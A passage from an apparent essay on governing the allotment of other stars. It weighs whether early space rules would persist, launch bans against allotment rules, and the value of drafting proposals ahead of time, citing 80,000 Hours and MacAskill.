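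80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that later decisions could override early rules for space, especially if settlement is still far off or if advanced AI changes the political order first. But it also notes that the United States Constitution has lasted while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. Historical examples can't settle whether early rules would last, because people remember the agreements that lasted and forget most of those that didn't. *On owning galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would survive superintelligent AI, in which case shares in AI companies would not let anyone buy a galaxy.

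This is a good reason for modesty about u, but people can still act on a low probability. Suppose a decision affects everything, getting it wrong would waste a tenth of the value, and the risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000 per year. It is worth waiting about 1,000 years to think if the result is certain to be permanent, and about ten years if there is only a 1% chance that it will be.

The objection also applies more to allotment rules than to launches, because any forecast of whether owners will respect a rule in a million years is political and probably bad, while whether anyone can catch a probe that left at 99% of light speed is mostly a matter of physics. So doubts about persistence should move allotment down the list relative to launches. They should also make us prefer rules that lapse or are easy to amend, since 80,000 Hours points out that early laws might lock in something worse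 than we would choose later. It thinks exploratory research carries much less of that risk.

### What happens if nobody decides

There are currently no rules on who can claim other stars. MacAskill expects that without an agreement, whoever reaches them first will keep them, so leaving the question open amounts to deciding in favour of the first to arrive.

This objection defeats any plan to simply postpone the subject. It is weaker against an enforced provisional rule such as a launch ban, which keeps the question open and the stars unclaimed. But a ban isn't neutral either. It favors people who never want settlement, since each renewal gives them what they want, and countries that need time to catch up. Those who would have launched first lose an advantage. The parties would have to accept this openly and agree beforehand on what would end the ban, or those in the lead would have little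 reason to sign.

They would also have to agree early, before the likely winners know who they are. 80,000 Hours argues that countries may compromise more easily about the very distant future, because any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to enjoy it. But rules made long before anyone needs them are also the most likely to disappear. Countries could reduce that risk by attaching simple rules to things they will need anyway, such as launch licences. One such rule, suggested by 80,000 Hours, would require uncrewed missions from Earth to be able to respond to messages after launch.

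If no agreement comes in time, written drafts could still help. *Carving up the future* cites the first Geneva Convention, which began when a Swiss businessman saw the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book with some concrete proposals. A five-person committee took these up and organised an international conference. According to the essay, leaders facing decisions about AI are likely to be confused, short of time and willing to borrow existing language. They might borrow a bad draft as readily as a good one, so the drafts need to be criticised well before anyone uses them.
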